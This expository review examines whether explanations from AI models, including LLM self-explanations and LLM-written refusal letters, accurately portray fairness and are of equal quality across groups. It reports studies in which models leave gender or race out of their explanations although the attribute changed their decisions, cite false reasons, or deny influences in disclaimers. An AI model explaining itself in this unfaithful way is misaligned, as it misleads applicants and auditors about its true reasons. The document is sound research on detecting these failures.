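A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can assess a loan application and write out its reasons in the same reply. It can also turn another model's SHAP values into a letter that the applicant can understand. Both explanations are prose, so the auditor has no surrogate whose approvals can be counted for men and women, but the two fairness questions still apply. For accurate portrayal, the auditor checks whether the text mentions gender or race when either influenced the decision. For equal quality, the auditor checks whether the text is as correct and complete for women as for men, and perhaps as kind in tone.

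### Changing only the applicant's gender

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, it chose the younger candidate 74 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the younger candidate, now a man, 30 percent of the time. In its explanations, the model cited the candidates' skills, traits and ages but never their gender.

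The example is based on a 2023 study by Turpin and co-authors, one of the first to document the problem. They gave language models ambiguous questions about two people and added weak evidence about each. The models often gave stereotyped answers and used the weak evidence to justify them, without mentioning the stereotype.

An auditor can run the same kind of test on a lender's language model:

1. Write two versions of each of 1,000 loan applications that differ only in the applicant's gender.
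2. Have the model decide on every version and explain its decision.
3. Pick out the pairs in which the decision changed. Suppose the model approved 60 applicants only as women and 30 only as men.
4. Check whether the imbalance could be chance. McNemar's test uses $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$, where $b$ and $c$ are the two counts. Here it equals 10, a value that chance would produce about once in 600 tests.
5. Read the explanations for those 90 pairs and count how many cite gender as a reason.

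*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) calls a bias "unverbalized" if the imbalance is significant and the model cites the attribute in at most 30 percent of the pairs that changed.

The test can reveal a pattern across many applications, but it cannot show whether gender influenced a particular decision. A language model may answer the same question differently when asked twice, so some decisions would change even if gender had no influence. In the example, the 30 changes in favour of men may be random, and so may a similar number of the changes in favour of women. An accurate explanation of one of those random changes would not mention gender.

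The test can also miss an influence. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) considers refusals that have several independent reasons, so removing any one of them would not change the decision. If a model would reject a woman for either her missed payments or her gender alone, changing only her gender would not reverse the rejection, and the test would not count her case as influenced by gender.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites a factor that did not. When the factor is gender, an incomplete explanation falsely reassures readers that gender played no part in the answer, while an unsound one wrongly suggests that it did. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) makes avoiding both errors a training goal. It rewards a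 model for mentioning a change in the input if and only if the change altered the decision, so a model cannot earn the full reward by mentioning every change.

### Hiring, lending and admissions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested language models on hiring decisions. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. When the prompt contained a résumé and little else, four open models treated Black and white candidates almost alike. The researchers then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small's gap in interview rates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. Every gap that emerged across the models and settings favoured Black or female candidates.

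They looked most closely at a setting where Claude Sonnet 4 chose Black and female candidates for interview 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, changing the candidate's race or gender changed the decision, but the model's reasoning never mentioned either attribute. Some of those changes may have been random, but a 10-point gap is too large for chance to explain all of them.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects to self-explanations in general because asking for an explanation can change the decision. In the hiring study, three commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason first, then returned when the prompt also asked for candidates from the top 10 percent. An auditor therefore has to test decisions with the same prompt that produces the explanations.

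Karvonen and Marks also edited the internal activations of the open models to neutralise information about race and gender, which cut the gaps to below 2.5 points. After this edit, an explanation that leaves out race is nearly accurate, because race has almost no influence on the decision.

Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search by having a language model read 30 of the applications, propose attributes that might matter, and write the paired versions. They applied this to seven models from 2025. The table shows the gender and race biases that the models mostly did not mention.

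| Task | Applications | Models with a gender bias | Models with a race or ethnicity bias | Size of the biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 2.7 to 5.1 points |
| Loans | 2,500 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 1.5 to 6.0 points |
| University admissions | 1,500 | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 2.6 to 6.0 points |

All of these biases favoured women or minority applicants. The search also found attributes that earlier studies had not tested, such as Spanish fluency in hiring and a formal writing style in loan applications. To check the method, the researchers instructed one model to apply 40 biases secretly and 40 openly. The method detected 34 of the secret biases and correctly excluded all the open ones. The real biases are less certain, because the 95 percent confidence interval includes zero for about a third of them.

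Under the counterfactual criterion of Dai and colleagues, changing a person's group should alter the explanation as much as it alters the output. An explanation can change in this way and still give the wrong reason. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often when a sentence in the application linked the applicant to a minority religion. In one pair of applications with identical debts, its reasoning treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. The explanation changed along with the decision, but it attributed the change to the debts. An auditor therefore also has to check that a written explanation gives the right reason.

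A model can also mention an attribute without admitting that it affected the decision. Arcuschin and colleagues count an attribute as mentioned even if the model dismisses it. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up demographic details far more often than the other models, and in loan decisions it described them as "irrelevant to financial underwriting". If an applicant's heritage did affect the decision, such a statement would be worse than not mentioning heritage at all, because it denies the influence. The test would still count the bias as disclosed. The number of unmentioned biases may therefore understate how many explanations mislead.

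### How much self-explanations reveal

Self-explanations can still be informative on average. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether they help an observer predict what a model will do in similar cases. The observer, another language model, sees one decision and guesses the decision in a slightly different case, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

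$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

The gain from explanations is the percentage by which they reduce the observer's errors, so raising accuracy from 80 to 85 percent is a gain of 25 percent. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations helped more than other models' explanations of the same answer, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. This suggests that a model has some information about its own decisions that an outsider lacks.

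Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that they led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not intervening, but it swerved when the genders were swapped.

On the Adult data, however, changing a person's sex, race or age did not make a misleading explanation more likely, but changing their education made one at least 40 percent more likely. Mayne and colleagues conclude that unfaithful explanations mostly reflect the difficulty of describing complicated reasoning rather than an attempt to hide social bias.

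This finding is compatible with the hiring and lending results because the two methods measure different things. Suppose changing an applicant's gender alters a lender's decision in 3 cases out of 100. An observer who reads explanations that never mention gender will still predict the other 97 correctly, so the omission barely affects the gain. But those 3 cases are all of the lender's direct discrimination, so an auditor assessing fairness has to test the effect of the protected attribute directly.

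Matton and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. For each piece of information in a question, they measured how much altering it changed the answers and how often the explanations cited it. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between the two. On 30 questions designed to provoke stereotypes, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the margins of error are too wide to be certain of the order.

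The model with the highest score left social bias out of its explanations more often than GPT-4o did, while GPT-4o more often left out the influence of its safety training. GPT-4o declined to choose when asked whether a rich man or a low-income man was incompetent, and it gave the question's ambiguity as the reason. It often picked the man who had asked for help once the information about wealth was removed, so the mention of wealth had evidently made it cautious. Both kinds of omission lower the score, but only leaving out social bias makes an unfair model look fair.

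Reading a model's reasoning for signs of prejudice is not a reliable substitute for testing its answers. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in the reasoning and answers of five models. The correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers was below 0.6 in most cases.

### Turning SHAP values into letters

When a language model explains a separate model's decision, researchers can check its text against the information it was based on. In the study mentioned earlier, Van den Bulck and colleagues compared letters with the SHAP values used to write them. The SHAP values may themselves misdescribe the model or be worse for one group, but the researchers took them as given and examined only the letters.

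The researchers trained random forests on data about German loan applicants, employees in Saudi Arabia, Portuguese secondary-school students and US law students, leaving out the protected attributes. From each dataset they drew 100 people with an unfavourable prediction. Five language models received each person's profile and the three features with the largest SHAP values, and wrote up to 250 words explaining the decision.

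Each model wrote letters under three conditions, in which the profile included the person's true protected attributes, left them out, or gave a false value for one of them, such as "male" for a woman. The researchers scored each letter for faithfulness to the SHAP values, coverage (which features and protected attributes it mentioned) and tone. A sixth language model extracted the claims from the letters, and 94 of 100 extractions were fully correct in a manual check.

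The conditions allow five comparisons. The table gives the number of significant differences for each. It describes the comparisons using women and men, but the study also compared groups by age, health and race.

| Comparison | Likely source of a difference | Faithfulness | Coverage | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men, attributes shown | Any | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Women and men, attributes withheld | Their other data | 4 | 2 | 0 |
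| Same people, attributes shown or withheld | Showing the attributes | 6 | 17 | 1 |
| Same people, true or false attribute | The attribute's value | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Women labelled male and actual men | Their other data | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The first two rows fit the earlier finding that withholding the attributes mostly removes differences in coverage and tone. Withholding them left as many faithfulness differences between groups as before. The counts are rough because some findings are counted several times. For example, three of the five coverage differences in the top row come from the same disclaimers about race and gender, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 added to some letters.

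### Plausible but false reasons

The largest faithfulness gap between women and men came from GPT-4o mini's letters to Saudi employees. According to the SHAP values, one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour. In 37 of 39 letters, GPT-4o mini presented it as a reason for refusing a promotion, assuming that longer experience is a sign of commitment. This level of experience was more common among women (53 percent) than among men (26 percent). The letters correctly stated whether the most important feature counted for or against the employee for 37 percent of women and 70 percent of men.

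Van den Bulck and colleagues attribute the gap to the employees' experience rather than the gender label. By a rough calculation from these figures, experience accounts for about two thirds of it. The direct evidence concerns age. GPT-4o mini gave the right direction for 34 percent of employees aged 21 to 30, and for 32 percent of the same people when their profiles described them as older. It did so for 68 percent of employees who really were older. For gender, no comparison that isolates a cause gave a significant result on this measure, so experience is a likely but less certain explanation.

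Some models also gave false reasons when the facts did not support the decision. For a third of the students, all three top features pointed towards passing, because the researchers had set a low threshold for assigning remedial classes. Two models from the company Mistral presented these strengths as risks, and wrote to students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". All three features pointed towards passing for 44 percent of students in poor health, against 25 percent of those in good health, so more of the letters to students in poor health were wrong.

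Withholding protected attributes could make such errors more common. GPT-4o mini sometimes replaced an employee's real data with the most common value among promoted employees. When the profiles left out protected attributes, the share of correct values in letters to women fell from 96 to 84 percent.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, the two most faithful models, had no significant faithfulness differences between groups. They gave the right direction for 99 and 94 percent of features, compared with 71 and 76 percent for the two smallest models. Accuracy this high leaves little room for a gap between groups, but most groups had around 50 people, so the study could have missed a small one.

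### Disclaimers that displace reasons

Claude Sonnet 4.6 nevertheless gave non-white law-school applicants less explanation. It told 38 percent of them that their race and gender had played no role in the decision, compared with 12 percent of white applicants. When the non-white applicants' profiles described them as white, the share told this fell to 10 percent, so the racial label caused the difference.

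These disclaimers took up space in a letter limited to 250 words. The law-school data had three features besides the top three. The 50 letters to non-white applicants mentioned these other three a total of 22 times when the profiles included race and 42 times when they did not. The difference averages only 0.4 reasons per letter, but the missing reasons were facts about the applicant's own case.

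Such a disclaimer can also be falsely reassuring about the model. The random forest did not receive the applicants' race, so the statement is true of its inputs. But like the earlier lender's model, which used postcode but not race, it could still reject far more non-white applicants than white ones. A reader could easily take "your race played no role" to mean that the model treats the groups alike, but neither the SHAP values nor the letter can show that.

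The opposite error also occurred. GPT-4o mini mentioned health in 28 percent of its letters to students in poor health and 2 percent of those to students in good health. Nearly half of these mentions presented health as affecting the outcome, although the prompt stated that the model had not used it. A student who believed such a letter would wrongly suspect discrimination based on health. Leaving health out of the profile almost eliminated these mentions.

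### Justifying the same decision for different people

The letters went to people with different records, so some differences between groups were inevitable. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* avoids this problem by fixing the facts and the decision in advance. It uses 80 short scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal risk. Each has two versions that differ only in a detail, such as the person's name, that suggests a different gender, race, age or religion. Five language models explained the decision for both versions, producing 400 pairs of explanations.

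The study scored each explanation on eight measures, including its length, the number of distinct reasons, how positive the wording is, how often it hedges with words such as "might" or "unclear", and the school grade needed to read it. It found significant differences on all eight. The two explanations in a pair differed on average by 30 words in length and two school grades in reading level. The average difference in length was 74 words for Qwen3 32B and 13 for LLaMA 3.3 70B.

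These results do not show that any group gets worse explanations. Like the significance tests of Balagopalan and colleagues, the study's tests used absolute differences, which cannot be negative. Explanations for two white men with different names would also differ in length. Without a comparison within the same group, or a repeat of the same prompt, there is no way to tell how much of the 30-word difference is related to the person's group.

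The signed differences are more informative because they show which group received more. The study reports 25 of them, of which only four were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. Explanations for women were 17 words longer than those for men and gave about one more reason. Explanations for Muslims gave 1.6 fewer reasons than those for Christians and were slightly harder to read, but this comparison rests on only eight scenarios. Explanations for racial minorities were two words shorter than those for white people, a difference that was not significant. No group received significantly more negative wording.

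Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, used a stronger design to study hiring recommendations. They gave five language models 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions with the same work history, and repeated some prompts to see how much the answers varied when the prompt stayed the same. The women's versions also included stereotypically feminine words such as "empathetic", and the men's included words such as "decisive". The models used more words for warmth and fewer for assertiveness when recommending women than when recommending men.

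To find out why, the researchers gave some women the men's résumé descriptions and some men the women's. The wording of the recommendations largely followed the descriptions, which therefore accounted for much of the difference in tone. The name, title and pronouns alone rarely had a significant effect on the wording, although they raised some models' salary estimates for men.

### Tone and fidelity

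Unequal tone is a failure of fidelity only when it changes what the reader would believe about the model. Suppose a lender's model gives two applicants the same 70 percent risk of default, but one letter calls the application "clearly too risky" and the other calls it "possibly a little too risky". This difference in hedging is a failure of fidelity because the readers will form different ideas of how close they came to approval. An auditor can check both letters against the 70 percent.

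Other differences in tone leave every claim intact. Van den Bulck and colleagues scored tone by counting positive and negative words:

$$S = \frac{n_{\text{pos}} - n_{\text{neg}}}{n_{\text{pos}} + n_{\text{neg}}}$$

GPT-4.1's letters to students averaged 0.44 for girls and 0.37 for boys. When the girls' profiles were changed to describe them as boys, their average fell to 0.36. GPT-4.1 had no significant faithfulness gap, so correcting false statements would not remove this difference. If the difference is unfair, it is because students with the same school record got less encouraging letters when they were described as boys.

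The difference is small, less than one word in a letter with 20 positive or negative words. The researchers did not test whether readers notice it or whether it affects their willingness to appeal. The word list is also crude, since it counts "risk" as negative even where the word only names what the model predicts.

Van den Bulck and colleagues suggest that differences in tone can be legitimate when they come from a person's own data, but generally not when they come from the gender label alone. Requiring the same average tone for women and men would ignore this distinction. For example, a Mistral model wrote more negatively about women's credit applications than men's, even when the profiles described the women as men. Women more often had an overdrawn account, which the model tended to call a "red flag", though this explained only part of the difference.

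Coverage is closer to fidelity than tone is. Every sentence in a letter may be true while the letter omits a reason that the applicant could have acted on, which makes it a less complete account of the model. If this happens more often to one group, the explainer does not have equal quality across groups. An auditor can measure coverage by comparing the reasons in the letter with the SHAP values. Tone has no such reference, so the best available test is to change only the label and compare the two letters about the same person.

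## The case for testing both, and the objections

The case for testing both accurate portrayal and equal explanation quality rests on four premises:

1. People use explanations to judge whether a model is fair.
2. People also use explanations to act on single cases.
3. An explanation that misstates the model's fairness harms the first use, and unequal quality harms the second.
4. Neither test reveals the failure that the other looks for.

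If all four premises hold, a lender whose explanations serve both purposes needs both tests. Experiments support the first premise well, but there is less evidence for the second. Some objections also reduce the number of cases in which the tests are worth running.

### People judge a model by its explanation

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) showed each of 160 online workers six defendants from the COMPAS data. The workers saw a simple model's prediction and an explanation of it, then rated from 1 to 7 how fairly the software had made the prediction. Some saw a model that gave weight to race, while others saw one that was trained on corrected data and gave race almost no weight.

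Participants rated the corrected model as fairer, and they rated predictions as less fair if the prediction would have changed had the defendant been of another race. One style of explanation named the changes that would have reversed the prediction, so it could state that a Black defendant would have received a better prediction if he had been white. Participants distinguished the affected predictions from the rest more sharply with this style than with a list of how much weight the model gives each feature. Both styles described the model correctly, so a lender could make its model seem fairer by choosing the list of weights.

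Fairness ratings also depended on participants' own views. The third who considered race an acceptable or neutral factor did not rate the uncorrected model as less fair. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of experiments, also found that the effect of explanations depends on context. In one study it covers, perceived fairness fell when explanations helped people understand an uneven distribution.

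Explanations can also mislead people who know the subject. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) asked 47 law students which facts a model should and should not use in bail decisions. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, so the researchers built a model that used both. They then showed 41 of the students either the model's own rules or one of three explanations, and asked whether the students trusted the model enough to deploy it.

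| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and criminal history | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation without race, gender or the preferred facts | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with earlier jail terms and missed court dates | No | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough. But chance alone would produce a difference as large as 1 in 11 versus 7 in 10 less than 1% of the time. The students trusted the model when the explanation left out race and gender, even though the researchers had warned them that the explanations were not causal. Of another six students who could ask for explanations broken down by race or gender, only one trusted the model.

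Lakkaraju and Bastani did not compare how often the model and the explanations classified each racial group as risky, so their misleading explanations may have reproduced most of the model's parity gap. They would still fail the counterfactual criterion, because changing a defendant's race can change the model's prediction but not the prediction of rules that never mention race. To protect readers like these students, an auditor has to test the counterfactual criterion as well as the parity gap.

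People who look for a protected attribute in an explanation can miss a stand-in for it. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model biased against women. One version of the model used gender directly, and another used the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college. Explanations helped participants recognise the unfairness in the first version but not in the second.

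Participants rated the second version as less fair, even without an explanation, when they were also told how strongly each university was associated with gender and that the model approved women at less than 80 percent of the rate for men. A lender that publishes an accurate explanation should therefore also publish the measured gap and name any features that stand in for a protected attribute.

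### Measuring the model instead

Testing whether an explanation accurately portrays a model requires access to the model, and anyone with that access could also measure the model's fairness directly. So the earlier reply from Dai and colleagues, that many people who rely on explanations lack this access, does not by itself justify the test.

Testing how well an explanation portrays a model's fairness is still useful when the person who reads the explanation isn't the one who runs the test. Even if a regulator publishes the model's parity gap, consumer organisations and journalists may go on drawing other conclusions from the lender's decision tree, so they need to know how far they can trust it. If nobody outside the lender will see the explanation, the test adds little to measuring the model itself.

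The objection does not affect the test for equal quality. Someone who knows that a model approves 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women still does not know whether the reasons in a woman's refusal letter are correct.

### Whether accurate explanations make decisions fairer

A deeper objection is that even accurate explanations may do little for fairness. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) argue, citing work by Deck and co-authors, that many claims about the fairness benefits of explanations lack nuance and reliable evidence.

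In their own experiment, 600 people read 14 short biographies and decided whether each described a professor or a teacher. Everyone received the same AI recommendations. When these were wrong, they labeled female professors as teachers and male teachers as professors. One group saw no explanations. A second saw highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "kindergarten", and a third saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as "husband". The two sets of explanations came from different models that gave the same recommendations, and each set was faithful to its own model.

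Participants who saw gendered words considered the system less fair. They also overrode its recommendations 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw job-related words, Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a university article on the study. But they were no better at identifying wrong recommendations. Accuracy was 59.5 percent without explanations, 56.9 percent with job-related words and 58.0 percent with gendered words, and the differences were not significant. The recommendations alone were right for eight of the 14 biographies, or 57 percent.

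The explanations did change how errors were split between men and women. Explanations with gendered words led people to override more of the stereotyped recommendations, right or wrong, which narrowed the gap in error rates, while explanations with job-related words widened it. Both groups of participants saw the same recommendations, so the system was equally unfair in both cases, but the people shown job-related words had a better opinion of it and made less fair decisions.

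Explanations designed around fairness may do better, though the evidence is early and comes from one small study. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) compares parole decisions that 48 people made alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus an explanation derived from a formal definition of fairness. It concludes that these explanations made the decisions fairer.

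The doubt is a good reason not to promise that tested explanations will make lending fairer, but a weaker reason to skip the tests. Lenders already issue explanations, and the law students' answers suggest that misleading ones can lead people to approve a model they would otherwise reject.

### Acting on a single case

The biography experiment also supports the second premise, because people made different decisions about the same individuals depending on the explanation. It is less certain whether better explanations lead to better decisions. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reviews many experiments and finds that explanations have often failed to help people judge when to rely on an AI system, and have sometimes made them worse at it. In some studies, however, people and AI together did better than either alone.

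Balagopalan and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much harm unequal explanations could do. In it, a law school admissions officer uses a model's prediction and an explanation to judge whether each student will pass the bar exam, and admits those expected to pass. The table gives the assumed probability that the officer decides correctly.

| Model's prediction | Good explanation | Poor explanation |
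|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.81% | 90% |
| Wrong | 64.97% | 68% |

The probabilities for good explanations come from an experiment by Bansal and co-authors, in which people judged the sentiment of beer reviews with the help of LIME. Balagopalan and colleagues chose the two probabilities for poor explanations themselves, reasoning that a poor explanation can make an officer doubt a correct prediction but can also help the officer spot a wrong one.

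One study kept average fidelity at 85 percent while increasing the fidelity gap between the worse-served sex and the average from 0 to 15 points. As this gap grew, the difference in decision accuracy between men and women also grew. By its estimate, unfair explanations would cause over 200 wrong decisions among the roughly 60,000 people who apply to US law schools each year.

The result follows directly from the four probabilities. If the model is right about a share $a$ of a group, and a share $f$ of the group's explanations are good, the officer's accuracy for that group is

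$$a\,[0.9281f + 0.90(1-f)] + (1-a)\,[0.6497f + 0.68(1-f)]$$

If the model is right for 95 percent of men and 95 percent of women, raising fidelity by 10 points raises the officer's accuracy by only a quarter of a point. In the most extreme setting with equal numbers of men and women, fidelity is 100 percent for one sex and 70 percent for the other. The officer would make about 227 more mistakes among 30,000 applicants of the sex with lower fidelity than among 30,000 of the other, which is close to the published estimate.

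These 227 mistakes are a difference between the sexes, however, not an increase in the total. Assuming that accuracy rises linearly with fidelity and that average fidelity stays at 85 percent, the extra mistakes about one sex equal the mistakes avoided about the other.

The direction of the effect also depends on the assumed numbers. If the model were right less than about 52 percent of the time, poor explanations would lead to better decisions than good ones. The simulation shows how a fidelity gap could become a gap in decisions, but it provides no evidence about real admissions officers. Balagopalan and colleagues call for studies with real users to check the effect.

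The second premise has other support, because applicants also act on explanations. Suppose a woman is denied a loan because of missed payments, but the explanation of the lender's model gives her income as the reason. She takes a second job, applies again a year later and is denied again. The wrong explanation led her to waste a year's work, whether or not explanations help loan officers. If women get wrong explanations more often than men, unequal quality harms them directly.

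### Different uses, different harms

The same explanation can help people recognise that a model is unfair and also make their own predictions less fair. In the loan experiment of Goyal and colleagues, each participant saw five men and five women in each round, and the model predicted on-time repayment for three of the men and two of the women. When the model used gender directly, participants who saw explanations were more likely to recognise it as unfair, but they also predicted on-time repayment for fewer women than participants without explanations did. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may help people rationalise unfair predictions instead of challenging them.

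The rise in participants' accuracy does not count in favour of the explanations, because the researchers had assigned genders to the loan records so that women repaid on time less often than men. Agreeing with the biased model therefore usually counted as correct. When the researchers told participants about the bias as well as showing them explanations, participants predicted repayment for more women. But compared with people who received neither, those who received both recognised the bias more often without making fairer decisions.

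The third premise is only roughly true, because the harms overlap. If an explanation conceals the role of gender in a woman's refusal, she may not complain about discrimination, so a false portrayal of the model can also harm an individual. Conversely, a journalist who collects refusal letters from 200 women may misjudge the whole model if the letters are less accurate for women than for men.

This overlap also makes it risky for a lender to run only one test on the grounds that its explanations have a single purpose. A lender may write its letters for individual applicants, but it cannot stop a consumer organisation from comparing them. The case for both tests is weakest when access to the explanations is restricted. For example, engineers who use a surrogate only to find faults in individual predictions have little reason to check whether it shows the model's parity gap.

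### Higher fidelity or a simpler model

The fourth premise follows from the earlier examples, where some surrogates with equal fidelity across groups hid the model's gap and others with unequal fidelity showed it exactly. People who accept this premise can still raise two objections, each based on a single remedy for both failures.

One remedy is to raise overall fidelity. For surrogates, perfect fidelity would remove both failures, but high fidelity is not enough. The three explanations shown to the law students matched the model on 97.3 to 98.9 percent of defendants, yet the share of students who trusted the model ranged from 10 to 88 percent. Of the two misleading explanations, more students trusted the model after seeing the one with higher fidelity. A lender that raised fidelity from 97 to 98 percent could therefore still mislead readers about whether its model uses race.

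The other remedy is to replace the black box with a model that people can read. Cynthia Rudin has long recommended this for high-stakes decisions. As Balagopalan and colleagues summarise the argument, an explanation without perfect fidelity is by definition wrong about some cases. If a bank decides loans with a six-term formula and publishes it, the formula itself is the explanation, so neither failure can arise.

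Using a readable model instead of a black box is the better solution where the readable model performs well enough. The law students' reactions support this, since only one in 11 of those who saw the model's actual rules trusted the model. But an auditor who must assess an existing black box cannot choose a different model, and a lender may keep its formula secret.

Replacing a black box with a readable model removes the explainer's errors, but people may still misunderstand the model. Studies by Goyal and colleagues and by Schoeffer and colleagues both used logistic regressions, which are among the simplest models, and explanations that followed them closely. Participants in the first study still missed the bias that worked through universities, and those in the second failed to identify wrong recommendations.

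### The right to an explanation in the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people subject to certain decisions based on the output of AI systems a legal right to a "clear and meaningful explanation". As Van den Bulck and colleagues describe it, the right applies to systems in the high-risk areas listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, education and employment. The explanation must cover both the part that the AI system played in reaching the decision and the main elements of the decision itself.

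Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, including those that determine which systems are high-risk, and Article 86 depends on that classification. To know whether the right has practical effect in December 2026, a lender also has to check whether the EU has adopted a postponement and what it covers.

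Article 86 does not mention groups, so it does not require an explanation to show how the model treats women compared with men. Even a perfectly accurate account of why one woman was refused would reveal little about that. Accurate portrayal matters under Article 86 mainly when an explanation makes a false claim about the individual decision. For example, a letter misdescribes the role of the AI system if it states that gender played no part when the model did use it.

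The article bears more on explanation quality, because every affected person has the right. If a lender's explanations are often wrong for women, many women do not receive what the law entitles them to. But the article sets a minimum standard for each person and does not require equality between groups. A lender that gave everyone clear and correct explanations would meet the standard even if men's letters contained more detail, while a lender whose explanations were equally bad for men and women would fail it.

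Article 86 therefore requires neither test. It does not specify a measure of fidelity, a tolerance or a comparison between groups. A lender could still use the results of both tests as evidence that its explanations are meaningful. High fidelity to the model would not be enough if a loan officer made the final decision, because the explanation must also cover the main elements of that decision. If the officer refused an applicant whom the model had recommended, a perfect account of the model would leave out the reason for the refusal.

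### A worked audit

Suppose an auditor tests a lender's published decision tree by running both the tree and the model on the same 1,000 men and 400 women. The auditor chooses demographic parity as the fairness metric. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| | Men | Women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants tested | 1,000 | 400 | – |
| Fidelity | 92.0% (90.3 to 93.7) | 89.0% (85.9 to 92.1) | 3.0 points (−0.5 to 6.5) |
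| Wrong approvals | 20 (2%) | 36 (9%) | −7 points |
| Wrong refusals | 60 (6%) | 8 (2%) | 4 points |
| Approved by the model | 60% | 40% | 20 points (14.3 to 25.7) |
| Approved by the tree | 56% | 47% | 9 points (3.2 to 14.8) |

The "Applicants tested" line gives the sample sizes, which determine how precise the other lines can be. It does not show whether the 1,400 people resemble the lender's real applicants. A sample of 400 women may include too few from a smaller group, such as self-employed women over 60, to support conclusions about that group.

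The tree matches the model slightly less often for women, but the interval for the difference includes zero, so the auditor can't conclude from this result that fidelity is equal or unequal. With 1,000 women and the same rates, the interval would run from 0.4 to 5.6 points and exclude zero. Fidelity also doesn't show whether the tree uses the same features as the model.

**Wrong approvals and wrong refusals.** These counts show a problem that the fidelity line hides. The model refused 240 women and 400 men. The tree approves 36 of those women (15 percent) but only 20 of the men (5 percent). The 10-point difference has an interval of about 5 to 15 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A refused woman who checks her data against the tree is three times as likely as a refused man to find that, by its rules, she should have got the loan.

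Among applicants the model approved, the tree is worse for men, refusing 10 percent of the men and 5 percent of the women. The two differences partly cancel out in the overall fidelity figures. Because refused applicants have the most use for an explanation, an auditor should report fidelity separately for them. The counts do not show why the tree makes these errors, or whether anyone intended them.

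The model's approval rate is 20 points higher for men than for women, but the tree shows a gap of only 9 points. The tree therefore understates the gap by 11 points and makes the model look fairer than it is. The error counts give the same result, since the tree understates men's approval rate by 4 points and overstates women's by 7.

Using the same people for both rates makes the comparison more precise. The 95 percent interval for the mismatch runs from 7.4 to 14.6 points. Testing the model and the tree on separate samples of the same size would have given a margin of error of about 8 points instead of 3.6. If the auditor had set a tolerance of 5 points in advance, the tree would clearly have failed.

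These rates measure only demographic parity, so they do not show whether the tree portrays equal opportunity accurately or meets the counterfactual criterion. They also do not show whether the model's 20-point gap is unlawful.

Popoola and Sheppard include a counterfactual test in a six-step audit that begins with the model's own fairness. Their last two steps address questions that can't be answered from the table. One repeats the measurements on later data, because explanations may become outdated faster for some groups than for others. The other is a study with people from the affected groups, because people who receive equally accurate explanations may differ in how well they understand them and how able they feel to object. The lender could ask refused men and women to name the main reason for their refusal and say how they would contest it.
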